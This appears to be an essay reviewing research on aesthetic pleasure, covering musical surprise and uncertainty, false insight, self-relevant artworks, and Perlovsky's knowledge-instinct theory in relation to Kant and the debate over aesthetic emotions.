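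Vincent Cheung and colleagues studied single chords in *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure* (2019). According to beim Graben, 39 adults listened to 1,039 chords from American pop hits, without the original melodies and rhythms, and moved a slider to show how pleasant each one was. Listeners enjoyed a very surprising chord when they had been confident about what was coming, and an unsurprising one when they had been unsure.

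We can illustrate this with made-up probabilities. A confident listener gives the most likely chord a probability of 15/16 and one other chord 1/16. An unsure listener gives the most likely chord a probability of 1/2 and eight others 1/16 each. A listener's uncertainty is the surprise they expect on average.

| Listener | Chord that comes | Uncertainty (bits) | Surprise (bits) | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
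| Confident | The likeliest | 0.34 | 0.09 | Lower |
| Confident | An unlikely one | 0.34 | 4.00 | High |
| Unsure | The likeliest | 2.50 | 1.00 | High |
| Unsure | An unlikely one | 2.50 | 4.00 | Lower |

Surprise alone can't explain this pattern, because both unlikely chords have a surprise of 4 bits. A rule that people enjoy chords that fit better than they expected can't explain it either, because the confident listener enjoys a chord that fits far worse than they expected.

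A theory of learning may do better, at least for whole melodies. Suppose two people predict the bent coin that lands heads 80% of the time. One gives heads a probability of 0.9, so they expect an average surprise of 0.47 bits per toss but get 0.79. The other gives heads a probability of 0.7, so they expect 0.88 bits but get 0.76. The first is too confident and the second is not confident enough, so both have something to learn. Someone with the right model expects 0.72 bits and gets 0.72. Similarly, when a melody is much more or much less surprising than the listener expected, their model could improve, and the table marks those cases as pleasant.

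The pattern is in doubt. Gold and colleagues found something similar for melodies, but the p-value for the interaction was 0.06. A later study by the same group, *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*, replicated the pattern and linked it to activity in the striatum. But Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés (2025), in *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences*, found the reverse in two large samples. Participants choosing between melodies preferred small surprises when uncertainty was low and larger ones when it was high. On the reasoning above, they liked melodies that were about as surprising as they expected, even though they had less to learn from them.

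Both teams connect their results with the reward of learning. If opposite patterns can support the same theory, neither tests it until someone specifies in advance which one learning should produce. The methods may explain the conflict. In the real melodies that Gold and colleagues used, surprise and uncertainty tended to rise together (correlation 0.44), which makes their effects hard to separate. A newer task varies them independently. *From Prediction to Pleasure* (Divarco, 2026) reports that 100 people who did this task in a scanner also liked medium surprise best, and that the amount they preferred depended on uncertainty.

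The preference for medium surprise is better supported than the interaction, and it also appears when experimenters control what listeners have learned. *The association between liking, learning and creativity in music* reports that people trained on melodies from an invented musical grammar found notes of medium probability the most pleasant. More creative people had this preference, while less creative people preferred the most probable notes. A preference for medium probability rules out present fit as the only source of pleasure, but it doesn't show that improving fit is the other source. None of these studies measured how much a listener's own predictions improved.

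The answer may also depend on which predictions are considered. Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure*, distinguish expectations that come from the sound just heard from those that come from long experience of a style. The two contribute to pleasure separately, so a listener may have a good fit on one and a poor fit on the other. Hansen, Dietz and Vuust (2017), in *Predictions and the brain*, add that predicting the next chord is different from predicting how much one will like it. A chord can be a pleasant surprise because it was better than expected, even if the listener predicted the music correctly. For example, someone who knows every note of a song may still enjoy it more than they expected.

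### When the answer is wrong

Pleasure often accompanies sudden understanding. In 2013 Claudia Muth and Claus-Christian Carbon repeatedly showed people black-and-white patches, some of which contained a hidden face. When people had an insight into a picture, they liked it more afterwards, and stronger insights predicted larger gains in liking. This result is consistent with pleasure following either improving fit or good fit, because the viewer's model fits the picture better once they have found the face. To tell which it follows, we would need to know whether the extra liking lasts as long as the viewer can still see the face.

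The feeling of insight is a fairly good sign of being right. Carola Salvi and colleagues reported in 2016 that solutions to several kinds of puzzle were correct more often when they came by insight than when people worked them out step by step. But when Amory Danek and Jennifer Wiley asked people to explain how magic tricks worked, some had an "aha" experience with a wrong explanation, though it tended to be weaker than with a correct one.

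In 2022 Hilary Grimmer and colleagues produced such false insights deliberately. They showed people words on a theme, then anagrams that looked like another word on that theme but had a different solution. People often had an insight for the wrong word, although again these insights were weaker than correct ones.

A false explanation of a magic trick can at least fit what the spectator saw, but a wrong solution to an anagram doesn't even use the right letters. The feeling must therefore depend on some quick estimate of fit, which a resemblance can distort, rather than on actual fit to the data. Perlovsky's equations don't allow for this kind of error, because they set pleasure equal to the exact change in $L$.

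The feeling from solving one problem can even affect how people judge something else. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) gave 300 people statements with one scrambled word, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". People rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, especially if the solution came with an insight, and this happened with false statements too. Solving the anagram reveals what the statement says but gives no evidence that it is true. If a drive to know relies on this feeling, it will sometimes reward people for believing a claim just because they read it at a satisfying moment.

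### Pictures of one's own life

People may also like a picture because it relates to them personally. In *Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks* (Vessel, Pasqualette and colleagues, 2023), 33 people rated how much 148 artworks appealed to them, and then how closely each one related to their experiences or identity. The more self-relevant people found a work, the more it appealed to them, and a replication with 208 people online had the same result.

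People might call a painting self-relevant because they like it, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They collected information about the memories, interests and identity of 45 people, chose photographs to match, and used a neural network to redraw them in the styles of existing artworks. Participants liked the pictures made for them more than those made for somebody else, and about as much as real artworks. Because the researchers chose what the pictures showed, liking a picture can't have been what made it self-relevant.

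Fit might help explain this. A picture of someone's home town matches a detailed model they already have, which might make the picture easy to take in. The pleasure would come from how well the model already fits rather than from any improvement, because the picture probably teaches them little about the town. Perlovsky could also appeal to the models at the top of the hierarchy, which he thinks unify a person's whole life. But a picture of the school where someone was bullied fits their memories just as well as one of a happy holiday, so if fit alone were responsible, they should like both equally. Vessel and colleagues point out that what relates to the self isn't always positive. Comparing responses to pictures linked to happy and painful memories would show how much of the appeal comes from recognition and how much from what people recognise.

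### Did Kant mean this?

Perlovsky calls all these feelings "aesthetic" because of how he reads Kant. In *Aesthetic emotions, what are their cognitive functions?*, Perlovsky (2014) argues that Kant came very close to connecting the aesthetic with knowledge, but lacked the science to explain the connection. Perlovsky thinks this is why Kant could only say what aesthetic pleasure is not, calling it "disinterested", and that later philosophers mistook this provisional description for the definition.

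In the introduction to the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant writes that discovering a single principle behind several different laws of nature gives marked pleasure. He adds that we no longer notice any pleasure in being able to sort nature into kinds, but that we must have felt some once. This resembles Perlovsky's claim that people hardly notice the emotions of ordinary recognition. It also suggests that the pleasure fades with familiarity, as we would expect if pleasure depends on how fast fit improves.

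But Kant doesn't identify this pleasure with the experience of beauty. On his account, when someone judges a rose beautiful, their imagination and understanding are in "free play", each stimulating the other without settling on a definite concept. In Perlovsky's theory, the drive succeeds when a vague model sharpens until it matches the signals, which is much more like recognising that something is a rose. His theory partly answers this objection, because the models he associates with beauty are so general that they stay vague and barely conscious, so they supply no definite concept. But the pleasure still comes from making those models fit better, and free play doesn't aim at a better fit.

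Kant discusses the traveller William Marsden, who had tired of Sumatra's wild beauty and was delighted to find a pepper garden in the jungle, with its plants in parallel rows. Kant answers that a day in the garden would have ended his delight, because regularity becomes a burden once the understanding has grasped it. So Kant does not equate beauty with high fit. But he also writes that we linger over beautiful things because contemplating them strengthens and renews itself, which doesn't sound like a reward that ends when learning stops.

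Disinterest raises another difficulty. Perlovsky takes it to exclude only everyday interests such as hunger or a pay rise, but Kant also excludes our interest in what is morally good. Kant thinks that pleasure in the beautiful can create an interest but doesn't come from satisfying one we already had. A drive to know is an interest we already have, so the pleasure of satisfying it would not be aesthetic in Kant's sense.

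In *Stopping for knowledge* (2020), Sarasso, Neppi-Modona and colleagues try to account for both disinterest and learning. They distinguish liking something from wanting it, and suggest that beauty is a pleasant signal of progress in learning that makes people stop acting and keep looking. In their experiments, people took longer to respond to musical intervals they liked more. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which the motor cortex was more active when people looked at paintings they found ugly than at ones they found beautiful. These results support the idea that beauty holds people still, but they don't show that anyone learned more as a result, and a person may also stop in front of a painting they have known for years.

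Perlovsky acknowledges that the feeling of beauty has not yet been shown to come from satisfying the knowledge instinct at the top of the hierarchy, and he calls showing this an important challenge for the near future. He also warns that words are poorly suited to the task. English has about 150 words for emotions, of which he counts at most 20 as appreciably different, while almost every phrase of music seems to him to produce a new feeling. He suggests playing people pairs of musical excerpts, asking how different the two feel, and using these judgements to map the feelings without naming them.

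### A separate kind of emotion?

In 2019, Winfried Menninghaus and colleagues proposed a different definition, in which an emotion is aesthetic if it contributes directly to a person's evaluation of how appealing something is. People can have these emotions about nature and everyday objects as well as art, as when they find a landscape fascinating or are moved by a film. Each aesthetic emotion responds to a particular kind of appeal, and people typically seek these emotions for their own sake.

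On this definition, the fear that Perlovsky expects when familiar objects stop making sense isn't aesthetic, because someone who can no longer recognise their front door isn't judging how attractive it is. The satisfaction of learning what "anamorphosis" means isn't aesthetic either, unless the learner also finds the idea beautiful. Being moved by a picture of one's childhood home would be aesthetic, whether or not it improved any model.

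Martin Skov and Marcos Nadal replied in 2020 that there are no aesthetic emotions. They argued that neuroscience does not support a special class of such emotions, and that the brain evaluates paintings and music with the same systems it uses for food and other rewards. Menninghaus and colleagues answered by defending the role of these emotions in aesthetic evaluation. The two positions are partly compatible, because emotions can play a distinctive role in how we judge a painting even if no part of the brain is reserved for them, just as stage fright is a useful category even though it is a kind of fear.

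Skov and Nadal's objection weakens the case for calling the pleasure "aesthetic" more than it weakens the case for a knowledge instinct. The brain could measure fit with a separate sensor and still send the result to the system that handles every other pleasure. That is at least compatible with the overlap between curiosity and hunger found in the striatum when people risked shocks for answers or snacks. Perlovsky could drop the word "aesthetic" without changing his equations, but he would then need a separate argument that the knowledge instinct has anything to do with beauty.
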